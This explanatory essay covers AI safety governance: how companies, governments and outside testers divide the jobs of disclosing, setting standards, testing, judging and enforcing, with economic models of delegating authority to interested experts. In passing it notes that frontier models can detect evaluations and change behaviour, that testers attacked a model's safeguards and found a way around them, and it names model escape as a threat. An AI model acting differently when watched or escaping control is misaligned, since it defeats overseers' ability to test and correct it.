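# AI companies in AI safety governance: supplying expertise or holding final authority over standards

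## What companies, governments and outside testers each do

AI safety governance consists of the rules, tests and institutions meant to keep powerful AI models from causing serious harm. It involves the companies that build the models, governments, and a growing number of outside testers, who are researchers and auditors not employed by the companies. The companies know the most about their models because they trained them, hold the test results, and employ many of the people who can interpret those results. They also make money by releasing models, so delays cost them. Policymakers in Washington and Brussels, like researchers, disagree about how much of the work of governance should rest with companies that have both this knowledge and this financial interest.

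### Frontier developers and their thresholds

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability then available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Definitions of "near" vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of these companies, includes any general-purpose model whose performance trails the best by a year or less. Lawmakers tend to use financial thresholds, which are easier to check. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic has also shared a draft bill with members of Congress. The proposal behind it covers a company only if its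 models are very large and it has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A young company with a strong model, small revenue and a modest research budget would be a frontier developer under Brundage and colleagues' definition, but neither bill would cover it.

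A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. A model may have such a capability but never use it, because its developer has trained it to refuse or added filters. Assessing the danger therefore always requires finding out both what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold.

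Most frontier developers write their own frontier safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. The risk threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the company must add stronger safeguards or hold the model back.

In a hypothetical case, a company builds 20 practice networks and has its new model attack each of them without human help. The company's framework sets the threshold at 10 break-ins, and the model breaks into 13. The company may now offer the model only to vetted customers until its safeguards stop hired testers from getting the model to carry out the same attacks. If the model had broken into only 9, the company could have released it to everyone that week.

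Nearly everything in this example is a choice. Someone chose 10 over 5, how hard to make the networks, and whether a run in which the model got halfway in counts as a break-in. Someone will also have to decide when the safeguards are good enough. In a company's own framework, people who work for the company make all of these decisions.

Governments can also set thresholds, including ones of other kinds. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Nobody can count future damage the way a tester counts break-ins, so this kind of threshold leaves a great deal to the judgment of whoever applies it, which in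 the draft is a federal judge in Washington. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, instead has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) set the level of cyber capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the director will set it through a classified benchmarking process, outsiders will have no way to judge whether the level is sensible.

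### Six tasks under one name

The word "governance" runs together at least six jobs, and different people can hold each of them.

1. **Supplying information:** telling others what a model can do, how the company trained and guarded it, and what has gone wrong.
2. **Writing the standard:** deciding which capabilities matter and how much risk is too much.
3. **Testing:** measuring the model, or inspecting the company's practices.
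4. **Judging:** ruling that the results do or do not meet the standard.
5. **Deciding on release:** making the model available, restricting who may use it, or withdrawing it.
6. **Enforcing:** imposing a cost on a company that breaks the standard or ignores the ruling.

The roles people confuse most often are testing a model and judging whether the results are acceptable. An outside laboratory may report that a model broke into 13 of 20 networks but have no authority to rule that 13 is too many.

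Nobody can supply the necessary expertise without the companies. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely reveal the exact conditions of a company's safety test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They add that much of the missing detail is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret, so requiring companies to publish everything would not solve the problem. Most outside assessments still rely on public information. When a developer grants access, it usually does so under a one-off contract, and it can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone gets to read it.

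None of this gives the companies a claim to the other five jobs. American regulation of medical devices that contain AI already separates supplying evidence from making the decision. The manufacturer must produce evidence that the device is safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether it may go on sale and can later take it off the market. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 such devices, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six ways of governing AI. A company that supplies excellent information meets only the first of three conditions for accountability that Rost takes from political theory: somebody must be able to observe the conduct, a competent body must be able to demand a justification for it, and that body must be able to impose consequences.

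Rost acknowledges a difficulty with separating these jobs, though. Most of those medical devices are narrow systems whose performance FDA reviewers can still assess for themselves. Recent frontier models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model's internals and training logs may not show an outsider what the model would do in ordinary use. Separating the jobs helps only if outside reviewers can check the developer's evidence. If only the developer's own staff can make sense of the results, the reviewers will end up repeating whatever the staff tell them.

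### Who has the last word

Final authority is the power to decide a question (what the standard is, whether a model meets it, whether the model may be released) even if the other parties disagree. A company can consult ministers and academics at length and still hold final authority. The usual names for kinds of regulation distinguish them by who holds this authority.

Under self-regulation, companies write and apply their own standards, singly or together. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a clear example. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive all their reports, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump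 called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The external auditor does some of the checking, but bad reports go no further than the company's own board.

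Under co-regulation, companies or private bodies write or check standards, and a public authority can overrule them. Brundage and colleagues propose something close to this. Private auditors would examine the developers, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" would accredit those auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The non-profit is modeled on the board that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. The government would have final approval of the non-profit's standards. Without that approval, the scheme would be a more elaborate form of self-regulation.

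Government regulation gives a public authority the final say over the standard and over whether a company has met it. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler comes close to this. Developers would have to give the NSA covered models before release for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days, and could generally deploy a model only after acting on the agency's recommendations. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the company may go ahead if the government misses its deadline. An agency with too few staff to finish a review on time would therefore leave the decision to the company.

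These labels describe single tasks better than whole countries. The table below shows roughly who handled each task in early December 2026. The American column covers only the federal government, since California and some other states have their own laws.

| Task | United States (federal) | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying information | Companies, mostly voluntarily | Companies, under legal duty | Companies, voluntarily |
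| Writing the standard | Companies | EU legislature, in general terms | Companies |
| Testing | Companies and testers they admit | Companies, with the Commission entitled to test | Companies and a state institute they admit |
| Judging | Companies | European Commission | Companies |
| Deciding on release | Companies, barring export controls | Companies, unless the Commission restricts access | Companies |
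| Enforcing | No dedicated enforcer | European Commission | No dedicated enforcer |

American companies decide whether and when to release their models, but officials can override them with export controls, a power that Congress wrote for other purposes. Trump's June order provides only for a voluntary scheme, in which a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly does not authorise licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two models that Anthropic had already released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer to comply. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic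 Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July.

The rest of the American column consists of commitments that have only just begun to come due. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Congress may change these arrangements entirely. Senate negotiators were already working in September on a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. But Trump can still veto legislation, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The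 New Congress* (2026), considers both the scope and the timing of any statute uncertain.

The European Commission's powers are firmer and very new. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office began by sending providers formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

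Britain has no statute aimed at frontier models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) does a large share of the testing before release, by agreement with the developers, but has no final authority. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic names AISI, the US government and several private organisations among those that spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

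### Two claims and the case against them

The first claim at issue is that frontier developers should share information about vulnerabilities, admit outside testers and report dangerous capabilities. The second is that they should not alone set the standards for their own models or decide which models reach the market. Under the second claim, companies could still take part in these decisions and strongly influence them, but would not have final authority.

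Few people reject the first claim outright. The accord's signatories accepted external auditors, and Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's draft bill would require large developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. People still disagree about how much access to give and on what terms.

Serious opponents of the second claim hold that the companies should decide because governments are slow, ill-informed or politically driven. The worry about speed is mostly about China. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of his order, telling reporters that America was ahead of China and that he wanted nothing to "get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

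The June directive is the strongest evidence for the charge of ignorance. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics. The company believed that the government was reacting to a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the demonstration it saw had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find unaided. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". This is only the account of Anthropic, which lost the argument that day. According to Zafar, the Commerce Department never explained itself, so an outsider cannot tell whether the directive was a blunder or a decision made on secret but sound grounds. Zafar also places the restrictions after the Pentagon had flagged Anthropic as a supply-chain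 risk. That sequence doesn't prove a motive, but it is easy to see why a company would fear that officials might use a safety power against a firm they had quarrelled with.

Still, a poor decision by a government supports company authority only if the companies would decide better, and they have a stake in the outcome. Private auditors are another option, which Brundage and colleagues favour partly because they doubt that governments have the expertise, capacity and agility to do the whole job. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Both may be right, in which case nobody is yet fit to judge the most capable models.

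### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can identify the conditions under which a decision-maker does better by handing a choice to an expert who knows more but has a stake in the outcome, and how those conditions change as their interests diverge. Such models cannot establish whether Anthropic or Google meets the conditions.

Experiments in other industries can establish cause and effect. For example, a researcher can randomly assign either the inspected firm or a central fund to pay each inspector, then compare the inspectors' reports. The difference is the effect of who pays in that industry and country. Applying this result to AI requires an argument about what the two cases have in common.

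Records of what AI companies have promised, disclosed and released cover the right companies but have no comparison group, because nobody can observe the same developers over the same years under a different governance regime. In Rost's sample, voluntary commitments are the weakest institutional design and also cover some of the most capable systems. He concedes that with only six cases he cannot separate the effect of weak design from the effect of governing something very capable. The ratings are also one analyst's judgement. Another problem is that the companies wrote many of these records themselves.

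Surveys measure preferences, often imprecisely. Crowell & Moring report that in an exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure would include both voters angry about their electricity bills and voters afraid of engineered pandemics.

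## When should the better-informed party decide? Economic models of expertise and authority

An AI company deciding whether to release a model weighs its own gains against its own losses, and it would bear only part of any harm the model did. Suppose a release would earn the company $2 billion and give customers another $1 billion of value beyond what they pay, but carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the release has an expected net cost to the world of $2 billion. But the company cannot pay out more than it is worth, say $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion and its expected net gain is $1.5 billion. If customers stood to gain $6 billion instead of $1 billion, the release would be good for the world. The company would release the model in both cases, because it ignores most of the harm and the customers' share of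 the benefit.

Companies do care about their reputations, and some of their staff care about the harm for its own sake, so the real gap may be smaller than these invented figures suggest. The company knows better than anyone how likely the disaster is. Since the late 1970s, economists have studied cases like this, where one party knows more but has partly different interests. They ask whether the less-informed party should take the expert's advice, let the expert decide, or decide without the expert.

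### What advice from an interested expert is worth

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works through a simple numerical version of the problem. The paper, funded by Britain's Financial Services Authority, is about financial advisers who earn commissions, but the mathematics also applies to a company advising a public body on a safety standard.

Let the right strictness of the standard be a number between 0 (very light) and 1 (very heavy), with every value equally likely. The company knows the number and the public body knows only the range. The loss from a wrong standard is the square of the error, so a standard that is off by 0.2 does four times as much damage as one that is off by 0.1. The company always wants a standard lower than the right one by a fixed amount, b, and the public body knows this. (Ottaviani's adviser leans upward instead of downward, which makes no difference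 to the costs.)

Precise advice cannot last in this setting. If b = 0.1 and the public body adopted whatever the company recommended, the company would recommend 0.5 when the right strictness was 0.6. A public body that noticed would add 0.1 to every recommendation, the company would then recommend 0.4, and so on until the numbers meant nothing.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that vague advice can remain credible. In their equilibrium, the expert in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the truth. At b = 0.1, the company can credibly report two ranges, below 0.7 and above 0.7, and the public body responds with the midpoint, 0.35 or 0.85. A company that knows the right answer is exactly 0.7 would like 0.6, halfway between those two standards, so it gains nothing by lying. If the right answer is a little lower, the company prefers 0.35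 and truthfully reports the lower range.

The number of ranges, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1. The average loss to the public is 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3. The first term is the loss if all the ranges were the same width, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal widths. At b = 0.1 the total is 0.031. Crawford and Sobel also found that advice carries more information as the two parties' interests move closer. In this example, the company can credibly report three ranges at b = 0.05, but only one at b = 0.25 or more, which gives the public no information.

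The public body could pay the company to be honest, with a payment that rises with the strictness the company recommends. If the body can pay the company but not charge it, the average payment is b by Ottaviani's formula. Here b is 0.1, which is more than three times the loss the payment would remove.

Companies also tend to address several audiences with the same statement. In Ottaviani's model, some readers correct for an adviser's bias while others take its advice at face value. With b = 0.1 and half the readers trusting, the company understates the right strictness by 0.2, twice its actual bias. The sceptical readers add 0.2 back and recover the right strictness exactly. The trusting readers end up 0.2 off and lose 0.04, four times what they would lose if everyone were trusting. So a regulator's skill at correcting for bias in a company's safety report doesn't help customers who read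 the same report, and may harm them.

### Letting the company decide

If the company sets the standard, the standard is always too low by b and the public loses b². At b = 0.1 that is 0.010, about a third of the loss from advice. The company uses everything it knows and makes a small, constant error, whereas an advised public body knows only which of two broad ranges applies. In Ottaviani's example, letting the expert decide is better than taking its advice whenever that advice contains any information. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) similarly finds, under more general assumptions, that the less-informed party should hand over the decision unless the conflict of interest is large relative to that party's uncertainty.

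At b = 0.3, the conflict is large enough that the public does better if the public body decides. If the company decides, the public loses 0.090. The company's advice is useless, but a public body that ignores it and picks 0.5 every time loses only 1/12, or about 0.083. The two losses are equal at b = 0.289, which is also the standard deviation of the right strictness, a measure of how far off the public body typically is when it guesses. Between 0.25 and 0.289, the company has no credible advice to give, but the public still loses less by letting it decide.

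| Company's lean (b) | Company decides | Company advises, public body decides | Company decides above a public floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.016 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 |

The last column shows an arrangement that Ottaviani takes from earlier work by the economist Bengt Holmström, in which the public body sets a minimum strictness and the company chooses any standard at or above it. The best floor in the example is b itself, and the loss is then b² − (4/3)b³, lower than under either pure option for any b up to a half. This is an argument for dividing authority, but the floor changes the company's choice only when a light standard would do. With b = 0.1, it constrains the company only when the right strictness is below 0.2. When the danger calls for a standard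 of 0.9, the company still chooses 0.8, so a uniform floor leaves the most dangerous cases unchanged. The public body also has to know the size of the company's bias to set the floor correctly.

Dessein also identifies cases in which it is best to give the decision to an intermediary. In the example above, with b = 0.3, this could be an auditor who also leans towards leniency, but only by 0.15. If the company advises this auditor, their preferences are close enough for the company to report credibly which of two ranges applies. The public's loss is then 0.066, lower than the 0.083 from an impartial body that learns nothing. An auditor somewhat sympathetic to the industry can therefore serve the public better than a strict one that receives no information from the company. This result depends on the auditor having no tests of its own and only moderate sympathy for the industry, and its sympathy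 may in practice depend on who pays it.

Dessein finds that keeping a veto over the expert's choice usually leaves the less-informed party worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This counts against requiring government approval before models are released. A company that fears a veto has reason to propose whatever will pass, so its proposals reveal less of what it knows. Supporters of a veto can answer that the conflict over frontier models is extreme, or that a public body need not remain so much less informed than the companies.

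Nobody has measured b for any AI company. The direction of the lean is also uncertain, since a company might sometimes overstate danger, perhaps to bring in rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Ottaviani shows that if the public body thinks the company equally likely to lean either way, advice can match the floor's loss in the table, which is 0.0087 at b = 0.1. That assumption seems a poor fit for release decisions, where financial incentives mostly favor one direction.

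### A public body that runs its own tests

So far, the public body has learned only from the company. Suppose it runs or commissions tests and forms its own estimate of the right strictness, with errors that average zero and have variance v (the average squared error). If it sets the standard at that estimate, its average loss is v, so it does better than by delegating to the company whenever v is below b². At b = 0.1, a test with v = 0.005 gives an average loss of 0.005, compared with 0.010 under delegation. This is an addition to Ottaviani's example, and I think it changes the argument more than any other.

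The public body can do better than the company without knowing as much. In the example, the company knows the exact answer but does worse because it aims at the wrong target. The public body's test has a variance of 0.005, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.07, less than the company's constant error of 0.1. If the company were off by only 0.05, the public body would do worse with the same test.

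Real companies don't know the exact answer. In another version of Ottaviani's example, the expert learns the truth with probability t and otherwise receives a meaningless signal that it cannot tell from a real one. The loss from delegation is then b² + (1−t²)/12. With b = 0.1 and t = 0.9, the loss is 0.026, more than double the earlier figure, so a much cruder public test would be enough to do better than delegation. But whatever confuses the company's own staff, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, will usually confuse outside testers too, which raises v.

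Testing can also make the company less forthcoming. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) extends Crawford and Sobel's theory to a decision-maker with some information of its own, and finds that this information can make the expert's advice less informative. With an accurate test the problem is minor. At b = 0.1, a public body with v = 0.005 could ignore the company and still do far better than it would on advice alone, which gives a loss of 0.031. A weak test is riskier, because it may make the company less candid while telling the public body little.

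Governments have leanings too. Suppose the public body aims at a standard that is off by g, whether too lenient if the industry has captured it, or too strict or erratic if ministers are using it for politics. Its loss becomes g² + v, so it does better than the company only when g² + v is below b². With b = 0.1 and v = 0.005, the company's loss is 0.010. A regulator with g = 0.05 still does better, at 0.0075, but one with g = 0.08 does worse, at 0.0114. If g is larger than b, even a perfect test leaves the regulator further from the right standard than the company.

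In these terms, the familiar complaints about government concern different quantities. Anthropic alleged a large v when it objected that officials had misread a minor demonstration before issuing the June export-control directive. The suspicion that officials were punishing a firm they had quarrelled with concerns g. Better testing would make a misreading less likely, but protecting against a grudge calls for courts, published reasons and officials whom a minister cannot easily dismiss.

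### Formal authority without knowledge

Unlike a standard, which can take many values, a decision to release a particular model is often close to yes or no, and this changes how advice works. The company recommends release whenever it prefers release, and a regulator with no other information can only follow the recommendation or ignore it. If the regulator follows the recommendation, the result is the same as if the company had decided.

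Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal (here the public body) and an agent (the company) each spend effort learning which of several projects is best. The principal picks her own favourite if she learns the answer, but if she learns nothing, she approves the agent's proposal because a project she chose herself might be worse. The agent then has real authority without any formal right to decide.

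The model can be used to calculate the value of formal authority to the public body. Let E be the probability that the public body becomes informed, e the probability that the company does, and α the fraction of the full public benefit that the company's preferred option produces. If each side's effort to learn doesn't depend on who holds formal authority, keeping it rather than giving it away is worth E × e × (1−α) of the full benefit. With e = 0.9 and α = 0.6, formal authority is worth 29% of the full benefit to a public body that is informed 80% of the time, 7% to one that is informed 20% of the time, and nothing to one that is never informed.

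Aghion and Tirole note an exception in a footnote. If one of the options would do the principal real harm, and the agent can prove facts about the options, even an uninformed principal can use her authority by refusing to approve any proposal until the agent proves it isn't the harmful one. A regulator does the same when it puts the burden of proof on the company, though it still needs enough expertise to recognise a proof.

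Authority also affects what the company is willing to share. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent decides whether to share information that would make the principal's own investigation easier. An agent whom the principal can overrule will share it only if it expects to gain more from an informed principal than from getting its own way. For example, a company would withhold the information if it were 90% likely to find its favourite option and would get half of that option's benefit if the public body chose instead. An agent with the final say risks nothing by sharing and may learn something useful from an informed principal. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this last result would hold for agents who respond to money, as AI companies do.

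This gives a possible reason why Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot block a release, gets so much voluntary access. It also means that a government that acquires a veto but leaves access voluntary should expect companies to share less, and may end up approving whatever they propose. A law that lets a government block models therefore needs to compel access too. If testers have access but no authority, they may learn that a model is dangerous, and the company can still release it.

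Time and staff matter for the same reason. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a principal who has too many agents to supervise learns less about each and approves more bad projects. She also investigates less thoroughly when a decision is more urgent. They give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they got involved only when the document arrived. A government that first sees a model 30 days before release is in much the same position, which it could improve by having testers start work during development.

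According to the theory, a principal should delegate decisions that are relatively unimportant to her, or on which she can trust the agent, and keep those on which the agent's preferred option is likely to be bad for her. Aghion and Tirole note that a firm's headquarters tends to keep decisions with large effects on other divisions and leave purchasing or manufacturing to the division concerned. By that reasoning, a public body might let the company decide a model's price, features and ordinary quality but keep control over capabilities that could cause an epidemic.

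Contingent delegation, as they call it, is a middle course between keeping a decision and giving it away. The agent goes ahead without approval, and the principal can stop the project later at some loss to herself, so she will do so only when the stakes are high. The European Commission's power to restrict access to a model already on the market works roughly like this. The arrangement preserves most of the company's freedom, but it depends on stopping still being possible later.

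### When silence counts as bad news

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert can say anything, true or false, and nobody can check it. That model does not fit a test result that an outsider can verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of verifiable information to two 1981 papers, by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which an informed party can withhold facts but cannot lie about them.

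Their result is more encouraging than anything above. Suppose that every company has tested its model for some danger, received a score from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely dangerous), and can either publish the score or keep quiet. A company with a score of 0 will publish. Buyers and regulators will then assume that a silent company has a score of about 50 on average, so every company with a score below 50 does better to publish as well. They will then assume that the remaining silent companies average about 75, so those below 75 publish too. This continues until, without any legal requirement, every company has published except perhaps the one with the worst possible score, and readers treat silence as an admission.

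The argument fails when outsiders do not know whether the company has a score. Suppose half the companies have run the test, all scores are equally likely, and a company that hasn't run it cannot prove that. A silent company may then be hiding a bad score or have none. The same reasoning now stops at a score of about 59. Companies with lower scores publish them, while those with higher, worse scores stay silent along with the untested companies. Outsiders rate every silent company at 59, but those hiding a score average 79. If 90% of companies have run the test, the cut-off rises to about 76, which still lets the worst quarter of results stay hidden.

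AI is close to the bad case, in which outsiders cannot interpret a company's silence. A frontier developer may run hundreds of internal tests, and outsiders generally learn only of those it chooses to describe. Brundage and colleagues complain that readers can rarely tell from public documents whether a company withheld a bad result. Requiring companies to run named tests, or to register each test before running it, would help more than asking them to publish more of what they find, because outsiders would then know when a result was missing. A duty to disclose results without a duty to test could backfire, since a company could avoid having bad results to disclose by not running the tests that might produce them.

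### Rivals, irreversible harm and the effort to learn

These theories mostly concern one expert and one decision, but frontier developers compete, and competition can change b. Suppose a company's b is 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from the fear that customers will leave for a less careful rival. A common standard that bound every company would largely remove that fear and lower b to 0.1. In the example, the loss from letting the company choose would fall from 0.090 to 0.010. So a company may sincerely propose a sensible rule for the whole industry and still fall short of that rule when left to itself. It may also propose a rule that happens to hurt its rivals. Theories with a single company capture neither possibility.

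Another defect of squared loss is that it treats a standard that is too lenient as just as bad as one that is equally too strict, which is hard to accept when one error may cause deaths and the other a few months' delay. Suppose errors on the lenient side count ten times as much. The company always errs on that side, so its loss at b = 0.1 rises tenfold, to 0.100. The loss from a public test whose errors fall evenly on both sides rises only 5.5 times, so the test can now have a variance of up to 0.018, rather than 0.010, and still beat the company. People who fear losing a race to China would give errors on the strict side the heavier weight. With the weights reversed, the test's variance has to be below about 0.0018, and the case for company authority becomes much stronger. Much of the disagreement about who should decide may be about these weights.

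Irreversible harm also undermines contingent delegation. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, neither the company nor a regulator can recall the copies. A power to intervene afterwards is then worth little, however well informed the regulator has become.

The worked example also takes the company's knowledge as given, but acquiring that knowledge takes effort. Aghion and Tirole argue that an agent who expects the principal to overrule it will put less effort into learning, which counts in favour of company authority. They add that the effect reverses when everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like, as with tax evasion, because closer checking then makes people behave better. Both effects could apply in AI safety, where interference might discourage companies from inventing new ways to measure a danger, but closer checking could make them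 run required tests properly.

What the company chooses to learn matters as well as how much it learns. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who can investigate what is best for itself, what is best for the decision-maker, or some mixture. If the expert has the final say, it finds out what suits itself and does that. If it can only advise, the decision-maker will discount advice based on such research, so the expert has a reason to learn things useful to both. In the cases they identify, the decision-maker does better by keeping the decision and taking advice than by delegating, the opposite of the ranking in Ottaviani's example. A company that must persuade a regulator has more reason to find out whether its model could help someone make a weapon than a company that answers only to itself, which can spend the same money finding out whether the model will sell.

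## Who may set the acceptable level of risk? Arguments for and against company authority

The worked example of the company and the public body assumed that a safety standard has a right level of strictness and that the company knows it. A real company can know a great deal about its model without knowing how strict the standard should be. That depends partly on how much danger other people ought to accept, which no test of the model can measure.

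### Estimating a risk and accepting it

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other dangerous industries first estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be, then, as a separate step, compare that estimate with a limit fixed in advance. The estimate is factual, though often very uncertain. Setting the limit requires value judgements about how to weigh possible deaths against benefits, how much to spend on precautions, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor.

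Suppose everyone agrees that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic by 1 in 100,000, and that the epidemic would kill a million people. They also agree that the model would speed up medical research enough to save 50 lives a year. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year, so the release would save a net 40 lives a year on average. One person would release the model, but another would refuse because she thinks a million deaths at once are far worse than the same number spread over time, and because the people who die may not be the people who gain. The company has no further fact that would settle their disagreement.

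Companies have mostly left this judgement unstated. Their frameworks set limits on capability, like the 10 break-ins in the earlier hypothetical case, and every such limit implies some accepted level of harm. But when Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

Regulators in older industries state acceptable risk as a number. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The different activities explain some of this 100,000-fold gap,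 but it is hard to believe that differences in engineers' knowledge of accidents explain the rest.

Expertise does not settle what risk is acceptable, and companies lack some of the expertise needed even to estimate the risk. They know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about how many people want to carry out an attack, how skilled those people are, and where society is vulnerable.

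Estimating the risk and setting the limit are also hard to separate, because whoever makes the estimate has to decide which harms to count. If only harm within 12 months counts, a biological weapon that takes three years to develop is left out. A public body that set only the final limit would leave many such choices to the company's analysts. Koessler and colleagues add that fixing the limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate.

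"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" says regulators are ultimately "the most legitimate actors" to set limits on acceptable risk. For now, it recommends that companies set their own limits and use them to help choose capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision.

### Interest, consent and competition

London's College of Physicians, which licensed the city's doctors, fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising without its permission. In 1610, Chief Justice Edward Coke held that the College could not be both judge and party, since it kept half of the fines. The College knew far more about medicine than Coke did, but it still had a conflict of interest. An AI company that rules on whether the risk from its own product is acceptable has a similar conflict, with much more money at stake.

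A defender of company authority can reply that manufacturers constantly make decisions that could hurt strangers, and that courts make them pay if they were careless. But no court could make a company pay for a disaster like the $500 billion one in the earlier example. The objection to judging one's own case is therefore much stronger for catastrophic capabilities than for ordinary product quality. It also applies to governments, which buy AI for their armed forces and may want the capability they are supposed to judge.

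Customers agree to a company's terms, but a patient who dies because attackers used a model to shut down a hospital's computers never agreed to anything. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the people affected as one of the recognised grounds for calling a risk acceptable. However, a strict requirement for everyone's consent would forbid aircraft from flying over houses. Withholding a model also affects people who were never asked, including patients its discoveries would have saved.

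In practice, instead of giving individual consent, people usually accept decisions by officials they can vote out. The public has no such vote over a company's board. But a frontier model could cause harm anywhere, and an American official cannot claim to speak for people in Nairobi or Manila. The consent argument therefore also weakens national regulators' claim to set the acceptable level of risk, though less than it weakens companies' claim, and it supports international agreement on the gravest risks.

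Competition discourages restraint and can also distort how companies measure risk. Suppose each company will release a model as long as it is no more than 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already on sale. Eight releases at that limit would more than double the danger, even though every company followed its rule. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar problem if companies count their rivals' expected models as part of the background risk, since each might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

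A public limit measured from one fixed starting point would stop this within a country, but governments also compete. A president who fears falling behind China has much the same reason to relax the limit as a company that fears losing customers.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Several AI companies have helped set out part of the case against their own authority. In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland, and confidential talks over the autumn produced ten principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, published them on 4 December. Its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), lists people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors.

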